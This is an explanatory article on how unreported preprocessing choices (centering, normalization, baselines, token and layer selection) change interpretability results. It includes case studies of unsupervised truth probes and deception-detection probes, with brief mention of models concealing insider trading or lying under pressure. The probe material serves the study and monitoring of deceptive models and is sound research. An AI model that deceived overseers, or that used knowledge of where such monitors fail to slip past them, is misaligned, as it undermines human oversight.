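# How unreported preprocessing choices make interpretability findings hard to reproduce

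## From recorded activations to a published claim

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network represents internally and how it turns an input into an output. For language models, researchers usually start with recorded activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each piece of text. Before analysing these vectors, they usually subtract an average, rescale, drop some positions, and choose a layer and something to compare the result with. Any such decision made before the result is a preprocessing choice. Some of these choices have no effect on a finding while others reverse it, and readers cannot tell which is the case if the choices are not reported.

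### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d = 768$ in the smallest GPT-2 model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. So if $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what attention and MLP contribute at layer $k$, the vector for one token after layer $\ell$ is

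$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. Because the stream is a sum, a large value that an early layer writes into it stays there until a later layer cancels it.

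The equation leaves out a step. Before attention or the MLP reads the stream, the model normalizes it, in older models with LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ numbers inside one vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm instead, which, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) sets out, has no mean subtraction and no learned bias.

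Centering subtracts the mean activation vector, averaged over many tokens, from each activation. LayerNorm's mean subtraction is easily confused with this, but it subtracts a single number, the average of one vector's components, from each of those components. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) derives that this removes the part of the vector along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. LayerNorm therefore does not center a model's activations across tokens.

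The division by $\sigma$ is also nonlinear, so researchers cannot split the normalized stream exactly into contributions from separate components. The usual workaround is to freeze $\sigma$ at its recorded value. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. For the direct effect of individual attention heads on the output, the frozen-scale estimate missed the true value by 49 percent of the average effect size (95% confidence interval 30 to 66). In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

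### Five families of methods

**Probing** trains a simple classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, to predict some property of the input from an activation $h$. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded at that point in the model, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

**Attribution** assigns each part of the input, or each internal component, a share of the responsibility for an output, often using gradients. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations for the same prediction.

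In **circuit analysis**, researchers look for a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Their main test is ablation, in which they overwrite part of the computation and check what stops working. In a related test, activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) rebuilds an activation $h$ from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Standard training minimizes $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where $z$ holds the feature strengths, $D$ turns them back into an activation, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors using few features. Multiplying all the activations by 10 makes the error term 100 times larger but the sparsity term only 10 times larger, so the same $\lambda$ produces much less sparsity.

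In **steering**, researchers add a direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations during a run, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, and observe the model's behaviour. The direction is commonly the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean on a contrasting set.

### The five choices

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the activations recorded at one layer for $N$ tokens. Centering replaces each with

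$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j.$$

The formula is simple enough, but it hides a decision about which $N$ tokens go into the mean.

Normalization comes in at least four kinds, and the bare word "normalized" fits all of them:

- Division by one constant, $x_i / c$, where $c$ might be the average length of the vectors. This preserves every angle and every ratio of lengths.
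- Division per token, $x_i / \|x_i\|_2$, which gives all the vectors length 1 and so erases any difference in size between tokens.
- Standardization per dimension, $(x_{ij} - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of dimension $j$ over the tokens. A dimension with huge variance then counts as much as any other.
- Whitening, $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x_i - \mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This equalizes the variances and also removes correlations between dimensions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) uses a version of it to correct a test for bias in word embeddings.

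The order of steps can matter too. Scaling centered vectors to unit length generally moves their mean away from zero again. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing through Contextual Embedding Transformation* (2021) alternates the two steps until the vectors stop changing to correct this. The phrase "we centered and normalized" could refer to that procedure, a single pass in either order, or ordinary standardization.

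The baseline is the input or value used to represent "no information". In attribution, it is a reference input $x'$, and the method explains the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ between the model's outputs on the actual input $x$ and on $x'$. In ablation, it is the value $b$ that replaces an activation $h$. This is typically zero, the activation's average over a dataset, or its value on an unrelated prompt.

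Token filtering restricts the analysis to a set $M$ of positions. The mean, for example, becomes $\mu_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} x_i$. Baroni and colleagues filtered tokens when they computed a typical standard deviation for GPT-2. They left out the first token and every end-of-text token because those positions consistently have higher variance, and they reported both the exclusion and the reason.

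Choosing a layer means setting $\ell$ and, strictly, also the point within the layer where activations are read, which may be before or after attention and before or after the normalization step. Researchers often choose by trying many options. The survey cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who searched over layers and token positions for the direction that best controlled whether a model refuses a request. Such a search is fine, but readers need to know that it took place and which data were used to make the choice.

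### A shared offset, worked out

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is a standard measure of how alike two activations are. Take the activations $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{100 \cdot 100 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{10001}\,\sqrt{10001}} = \frac{9999}{10001} \approx 0.9998,$$

so they look almost identical. Their mean is $(100, 0)$. Subtract it, and what remains is $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with cosine $-1$: exact opposites. The first dimension is an offset that both vectors share. It says nothing about how they differ, yet it fixes the uncentered answer almost completely.

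Subtracting the mean of any two distinct vectors from each of them makes them exact opposites, so their cosine is always $-1$. In practice, the mean comes from a larger set of tokens, and the cosine depends on that set. For the vectors $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$, subtracting a mean of $(99, 0)$, one percent below their own, gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose cosine is 0. Subtracting $(90, 0)$ instead gives a cosine of 0.98. When the offset is large compared with the signal, small differences in the estimated offset can move the cosine across most of its range.

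Real models have offsets on this scale. *IsoScore* (2021) reports a mean vector for GPT-2 with entries from −32 to 198. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measures how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity in four transformers. In the final layer of one of them, XLNet, a single dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged −0.08. In the two layers before it, one dimension contributed 99 percent or more of the expected similarity between random tokens.

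Timkey and van Schijndel found that the "rogue" dimensions that dominate cosine similarity vary a lot from token to token. This variation can change how the similarities rank, whereas a constant offset would push them all towards 1 and leave their ranking mostly unchanged. When the researchers removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, the similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained less than 3 percent of the variance in the original ones. Standardizing each dimension corrects the problem, but centering alone does not. After standardization, cosine similarity matched human judgments of word similarity more closely. The researchers also ablated dimensions one at a time and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions.

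Researchers can instead keep the raw activations and report a reference value. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, considers a word whose activations in different contexts have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. If random words average near 0, context barely affects this word. If random words average 0.99, the word's activations differ more across contexts than the activations of two random words differ from each other.

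Centering is not the correct choice for every analysis. Some researchers use the average cosine between random tokens to measure how evenly a model spreads its activations over all directions. *IsoScore* shows that subtracting the mean brings this average to about 0 whatever the shape of the data, so after centering, the measure would indicate perfect evenness even for unevenly spread activations.

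### Outliers on a few tokens

Unlike the offsets above, which sit on every token, massive activations occur on only a few tokens and need a different remedy. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for single values that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude of their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest reached 2,622 against a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the paper's example qualified, all in two fixed dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30. The affected tokens vary by model. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations on the first token only, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them on words such as "and" and "of".

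An older term, "outlier features", refers to dimensions whose activations are large on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them were dimensions where massive activations appear.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the rise and fall across layers to one or two early blocks that write the extreme values into the residual stream and a few late blocks that write matching values of opposite sign. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single channel in the input to the early block switches the effect on. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after that block, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for any input. An analysis that includes the first token therefore includes a very long vector that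 carries almost no information about the text.

Centering does not remove such outliers and can spread them. Suppose someone computes the mean over a 128-token text in which one token has the value 2,622 in some dimension. That token alone adds $2622/128 \approx 20$ to the mean in that dimension. After subtraction the other 127 tokens carry an offset of about −20 there, a hundred times the median magnitude, where before they had none. Leaving the token out of the mean avoids the problem entirely. (Massive activations can also distort the scores by which researchers grade SAEs.)

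Massive activations also show how much the choice of baseline can change an ablation result. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the four values in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear. When they used zeros, the model collapsed: its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. When they used the values' own averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy changed by 0.01 points. The zero baseline shows that the four values are indispensable, and the mean baseline shows that their variation does not matter. If a paper reported only "we ablated these activations", readers could not tell which claim had been tested.

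### What it means to reproduce a finding

Researchers use "reproduce" for several activities that test different things. Rerunning a paper's code on the same model and data can confirm that the code produces the published number. But the rerun repeats every preprocessing choice, reported or not, so it cannot show whether the finding depends on one of them.

Repeating a study from its written description is harder than rerunning its code, but it exposes omissions because the second team has to guess at whatever the text leaves out. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend that machine learning researchers try to reproduce key findings without access to the paper's code. They distinguish checking a result, which uses methods as close as possible to the original, from checking a conclusion, which uses independent methods.

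A failed replication is even harder to interpret when the claim is tested on new models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before it writes the line. Their strongest evidence was a steering experiment that changed the rhyme only when applied at the line break before that line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran the same kind of intervention on four much smaller open models. It again worked at only one position, but this was at or next to the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, and steering at the line break had no effect. The difference might reflect the size of the models, the different method Jacopin had to use to find the features, or a limit of the original claim. Jacopin calls the work a stress test rather than a faithful reproduction, and interprets the result as a boundary condition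 rather than a refutation. The original report gives no numerical steering strength, so a fully faithful reproduction was not possible anyway.

### Undisclosed flexibility and the multiverse

The tools for thinking about unreported choices come from psychology, where many published effects failed to replicate in the early 2010s. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data lets researchers present almost anything as significant. In an idealized case where an effect does not exist and each of ten independent analyses has a 5 percent chance of finding it anyway, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). A paper that reports only the false positive would look sound because readers could not see the other analyses.

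Researchers can leave details out of a methods section without acting in bad faith. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed researchers about analyses they had run for nine published studies but left out of the papers. Of the reasons given for trying alternatives, 45 percent involved looking for a desired result, but another 30 percent were that the planned analysis had failed. The reasons for leaving results out were also mixed. In 29 percent of instances, the researchers kept only the results they wanted; in 31 percent, they had come to think the other analysis was incorrect; and in 10 percent, the alternatives had produced similar results. The sample is small and mostly from one field, human-computer interaction, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common each practice is.

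Steegen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). The analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs every combination (each one is called a specification), and reports all the results. They tried this on a contested study of whether the menstrual cycle and relationship status affect women's political preferences, and found the effect under some specifications but not others, depending particularly on who counted as "single". The specification curve of Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) displays such results by plotting the estimates from all specifications in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath.

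In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) brought the method to machine learning. One of their cases was a dispute over which of two training algorithms gives more accurate image classifiers. The answer depended almost entirely on the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and each algorithm was more accurate in part of the range.

In interpretability, the number of specifications grows quickly. Two options for centering, five for normalization (including none), three baselines, two token filters and 32 layers give 1,920 combinations, though many would be redundant or senseless for any one method. Varying one choice at a time requires fewer runs. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an automated system that does this for up to 20 choices per paper, once it has reproduced the original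 finding. However, this approach can miss interactions between choices. If the original analysis drops the first token and does not center, changing either choice alone never produces the offset of −20 computed above, but changing both does. A full multiverse analysis would reveal the offset, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) has since applied that approach to a circuit.

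## Normalizing statement pairs in an unsupervised truth probe

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) includes a centering step, and how researchers center the activations can change what the probe finds. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, even when its output is false. Many probes, including those that safety researchers train to detect deception, learn from labelled examples, but CCS trains without labels because human labels may be wrong on questions that people cannot reliably answer.

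### How CCS works

The method starts from yes-no questions. For each question $q_i$, researchers build two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$). One text is true and the other false, but the training data do not include which. The researchers run both texts through the model, record the activation $\phi$ at the last token, and center the two halves of the dataset separately:

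$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the mean over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ the mean over all the "No" texts.

A linear probe then turns each centered activation into a probability that the text is true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over the pairs:

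$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve that, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards 0. To answer a question, Burns and colleagues averaged $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and checked whether the result was above 0.5. The losses do not determine which side of 0.5 means "Yes", so the researchers used the test labels for this one decision, choosing the assignment with the higher accuracy.

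CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent. A probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7 percent.

### Why the two halves need separate means

Without centering, a probe could output 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text. Its consistency loss would be $[1 - (1 - 0)]^2 = 0$ and its confidence loss $\min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$, so training could not improve on it. But this probe would answer "Yes" to every question and be right half the time on a balanced dataset. It would have learned only which word the researchers appended, which is easy to detect because it shifts the activations in much the same way in every pair. Subtracting $\mu^+$ from the "Yes" activations and $\mu^-$ from the "No" activations removes this shift, but subtracting a single mean from both would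 not.

Even when the "Yes" and "No" texts have equal means, a probe can sometimes still distinguish them. Suppose its direction gives four "Yes" texts the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four "No" texts the values −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, but the sign still identifies the word correctly in six of the eight texts. A comment on Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) suggests using something like a median instead, since outliers distort a mean.

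### A random word captures the probe

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any binary property of the questions can satisfy the consistency conditions of Burns and colleagues, who had argued that few features other than truth would. For any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, setting $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ makes both losses zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such rule, or that training would find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

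In the first experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla was given film reviews to classify as positive or negative. A random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed", with the same word in both texts of a pair. The unsupervised probes classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance on the altered ones. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

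The random word probably affected the probes more because the researchers read the activation at the last token, which belonged to that word in the altered prompts. In their second experiment, the last token belonged to the sentiment label, and the distraction was the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, placed earlier in the prompt. The probes still predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

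The two papers also differ in which runs they report. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs, so readers can see that the same data and settings produced probes for different features.

### From the CCS loss to variance

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the most prominent feature tends to win. Fix a direction $\theta$, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of a pair's two centered activations onto it. The variance of their difference is

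$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY] - (E[X] - E[Y])^2.$$

Centering makes $E[X]$ and $E[Y]$ zero, so the last term disappears. The first two terms are large when the projections lie far from zero, which gives probabilities near 0 or 1 and a low confidence loss. The third term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which they must for the two probabilities to add up to 1 (taking $b = 0$). So a direction along which the pairs differ a lot tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever feature it represents.

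For example, projections of 3 and −3 give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05 and a total loss of 0.002. Projections of 0.3 and −0.3 are just as consistent, but their loss is 0.18. The link is only a tendency, because training can also lower the loss by making $\theta$ longer.

Burns and colleagues had already tried a variant that maximizes this variance directly, by taking the top principal component of the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$. Its average accuracy was 70.1 percent, barely below that of CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, concluded that the statement pairs account for most of the performance and the consistency loss adds little. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later tested each loss alone. The directions learned with only the confidence loss had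 an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while those learned with only the consistency loss had almost no overlap with the leading components.

This still leaves a puzzle about "Banana" and "Shed". The same word follows both texts of a pair, so it should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations, such as "positive, then Banana", along directions of their own. In simplified form, the difference within a pair is then

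$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = w \pm t + u_k,$$

where $w$ is the effect of the answer word, $t$ is the effect of truth (with a sign that depends on the correct answer), and $u_k$ is an extra effect that depends on the random word $k$. With balanced data, centering over the whole dataset subtracts $w + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_{\text{Banana}} + u_{\text{Shed}})$. What remains is $\pm t \pm \tfrac{1}{2}(u_{\text{Banana}} - u_{\text{Shed}})$, and if the second part is larger than the first, the probe follows the random word. Centering the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs separately would leave only $\pm t$.

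Burns and colleagues already centered activations separately for each prompt template. By this derivation, treating the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts as two templates would have removed the distraction. But researchers may not know which feature is distracting.

### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues' solution, Cluster-Norm, finds the groups automatically:

1. Average the two activations in each pair.
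2. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately, to zero mean and unit variance.
4. Train the probe on the result.

Clustering the pair averages is meant to keep normalization from removing the truth feature. Every pair contains one true and one false text, so the effect of truth should cancel in the average and the clusters should not separate by correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that they assume this, and that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

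Their main tests used residual stream activations from layer 24 of Mistral-7B, with 50 probe fits per experiment. They chose that layer, at 75% of the model's depth, after preliminary experiments gave higher accuracies between 50% and 90%. The accuracies against the correct labels were as follows.

| Experiment | CCS, whole-set | CCS, clustered | Principal component, whole-set | Principal component, clustered | Supervised probe |
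|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| True or false claims, "professor" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In the random-word experiment, changing the normalization while keeping the model, texts and probing methods the same raised the result from near chance to about 0.8. Someone who saw only the whole-set results might conclude that the unsupervised methods cannot find sentiment in these activations. However, clustering barely helped the principal-component variant when the prompt included Alice's opinion, and it made the probes worse on Phi-2, a smaller model. Across the six models tested, clustering usually helped when the prompts contained a distraction.

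### What the replication exposed

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about company texts because she dislikes capitalism. In the original experiment, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer for these texts. In the three models Laurito and colleagues tried, the original CCS was highly accurate. On Mistral-7B, no probe learned Alice's view, even though the prompt reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers on company texts from 0.96 to 0.39.

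They think model size is the most likely reason, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. The original results also varied by model. Farquhar and colleagues had found high accuracy with and without the misleading examples on T5-FLAN-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

Laurito and colleagues also had to guess how normalization was combined with the train-test split, because the earlier paper mentions normalization but gives no details of a split. They applied cluster normalization to the training set, which was 70 percent of the data, and whole-set normalization, as in Burns and colleagues' work, to the remaining 30 percent, which they used for testing. They reasoned that a useful probe should work on new data that may not belong to any of the training clusters. The accuracies in the table therefore measure how well a direction learned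 from cluster-normalized activations transfers to activations normalized as a whole set.

Normalizing a test set with its own mean also prevents people from using the probe on a single new question. The mean of the "Yes" half is then the activation itself, so subtracting it always leaves zero. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the means from the training set.

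The scaling step differs between papers that describe it as the same. Burns and colleagues' main equation has no scaling, but their appendix adds division by a constant based on the average length of the activations and describes this as less essential than centering. Farquhar and colleagues write that they normalize as Burns and colleagues did, but specify dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. Dividing each dimension separately can change which directions have the highest variance, and CCS tends to favor those directions.

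### The model's knowledge or a simulated character's

Better normalization can remove the effect of a distracting word, but it cannot show whose knowledge the probe has found. Language models can represent what other people believe, and the beliefs of a consistent character satisfy the CCS conditions just as well as the model's own knowledge does. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem in future methods that add more consistency conditions. They also caution that a probe that appears to track Alice's opinion might only detect whether her word and the appended label match.

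The last two rows of the table come from Laurito and colleagues' test of this issue. They had Mistral-7B judge claims, many based on common misconceptions, using either a plain prompt or one that first described a careful Professor Smith. CCS accuracy was 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.76 with the professor prompt, and cluster normalization made almost no difference to either. The supervised probe scored 0.81 with both. This suggests that the correct answers were equally decodable under both prompts and that the professor prompt mainly made them more prominent. The results don't show whether the probe found the model's own representation of the truth or its prediction of what a professor would say.

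### Later findings on CCS

Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points per dataset. On several datasets, accuracy depended heavily on the starting point. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent when they read the activations at the answer token. They replaced the training with an eigenvalue problem, whose exact solution doesn't depend on a random start. This method was as accurate as CCS where CCS was stable, and elsewhere its accuracy usually fell between that of the best and worst CCS runs.

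The eigenvalue method also produces a ranked list of directions. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

The same experiments show how much the choice of token can matter. For statements about which country a city is in, the principal-component variant scored 99 percent at the answer token and 51 percent at the full stop right after it. Truth was still easy to decode at the full stop, but from the second component, which scored 97 percent. CCS itself scored at least 98 percent at both tokens.

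Researchers have also continued to apply CCS to safety questions. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) used it to test whether models internally separate harmful statements from safe ones. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with a meaningless string. This worsened the scores of models whose representations had separated the statements well, which is some evidence that those scores depended on the meaning of the negation, not just the presence of an extra word.

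Results for cluster normalization have been less encouraging since 2024. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems with two proposed solutions, and added a remark that a professor favored one of the answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and cluster normalization did not appreciably improve on the original centering for either CCS or the principal-component variant. They disclose that they selected the layer by its CCS accuracy on the unaltered problems, so this nominally unsupervised test relied on labels for a preprocessing choice.

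Canavan and colleagues also tested a weakness of centering. If every proposed solution in the training set is wrong, every text that affirms a solution is false and every text that rejects one is true, so subtracting each group's mean should remove the truth feature along with the answer word. Yet CCS did about as well with such a training set as with a balanced one, or better. It did significantly worse with only correct solutions, even though the same argument applies. Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising, and the centering argument alone cannot explain why the two cases differ.

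## Layer, tokens and prompts in deception probes

Unlike CCS, most deception probes need labels. Researchers can get these easily by telling a model to be honest in one set of conversations and deceptive in another, then training a classifier on the activations to distinguish the two. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published this instruction-pair design in 2025 and found that the probe also detected deception in quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. Other teams have since rebuilt the probe with different prompts, layers and tokens, which gives some evidence about which of these choices matter.

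### How an instruction-pair probe works

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build the probe as follows:

1. They write two system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. The default pair tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world.
2. Under each prompt, they insert the same factual sentence as the model's response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The model does not write the sentence itself.
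3. They record the residual stream at one layer for every response token except the last five.
4. They standardize each dimension to mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset.
5. They train a logistic regression to predict which of the two prompts the model received.
6. They average over the remaining tokens to get one score per response.

If $M$ is the set of tokens they keep, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left(w^\top z_i + b\right),$$

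where $z_i$ is the standardized activation at token $i$.

The sentence is the same under both prompts, so the probe cannot get the label from its wording and has to rely on how the system prompt changes the model's processing of the same words. The researchers drop the last five tokens because a fragment like "The blue whale is the..." can still become a true or a false statement. Up to that point, the activations can reflect an intention to deceive, but not whether the finished sentence is true. "Deceptive" would also be a poor label for the final tokens when the model has completed a true statement under the deceptive prompt, because it has not deceived anyone.

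Even this simple recipe leaves room for variation. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt the probe using only true facts, but cut the last five words, which can be more than five tokens. Natarajan and colleagues describe their training sentences as "true and false" in some passages and as true facts in another. Their default deceptive prompt has "a deceptive person" in the main text and "a dishonest person" in the appendix. The ambiguity about the facts probably makes little difference, but the wording of the prompt might.

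### The system prompt dominates

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to find out which choices matter. They varied the prompt pair, the set of training facts, the layer (20, 25 or 31) and the rule for selecting tokens. The prompt pair counts as a preprocessing choice because it determines what the "deceptive" activations are compared with.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The test set for this step was 150 responses from three deception datasets. They then split the variance in AUC among the four choices, and did the same for Llama 3.3 70B.

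| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The effect of the prompt is clearest on the "known facts" dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. The default probe's AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. A probe trained with a different prompt pair reached 0.697. In that pair, the honest prompt was an instruction to tell the truth even when inconvenient, and the deceptive prompt was an instruction to give the more favorable answer even if inaccurate.

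Across ten datasets, the default prompts averaged 0.689, the best single alternative 0.721, and the best prompt pair for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is biased upward because the researchers chose each pair using the same data they tested it on. As a check, they repeatedly split each dataset in half. The best pair on one half was also the best on the other 45 percent of the time, against 6 percent expected by chance. On MASK's known facts, nine of ten splits led to the same choice, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement there.

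When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes directly on part of each evaluation dataset, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such probes may exploit quirks of a dataset, but the result suggests that the default probe scores low because of the contrast it learned from, not because the activations lack the relevant information.

The prompt's effect also makes papers harder to compare. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe had an AUC of 0.706 on a role-playing dataset where the original Apollo probe had 0.964. They suggest model size as the likely reason, since they used Llama 3.1 8B and Apollo used a 70B model. However, they also replaced the "pretend" prompts with "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant". The smaller model and the new prompts could each account for some of the gap.

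### What a small share for layer means

A choice's variance share measures how far apart the average results for its options are, relative to the total spread. If $y_i$ is the AUC of probe $i$, $\bar{y}$ the overall mean, and $\bar{y}_a$ the mean of the $n_a$ probes that use option $a$, the share is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_a n_a(\bar{y}_a - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

These shares are based on squared differences, which makes small effects look smaller. A choice's typical effect on AUC is proportional to the square root of its share. On Gemma, the prompt's share is 26 times the layer's, but its typical effect on AUC is only about 5 times as large.

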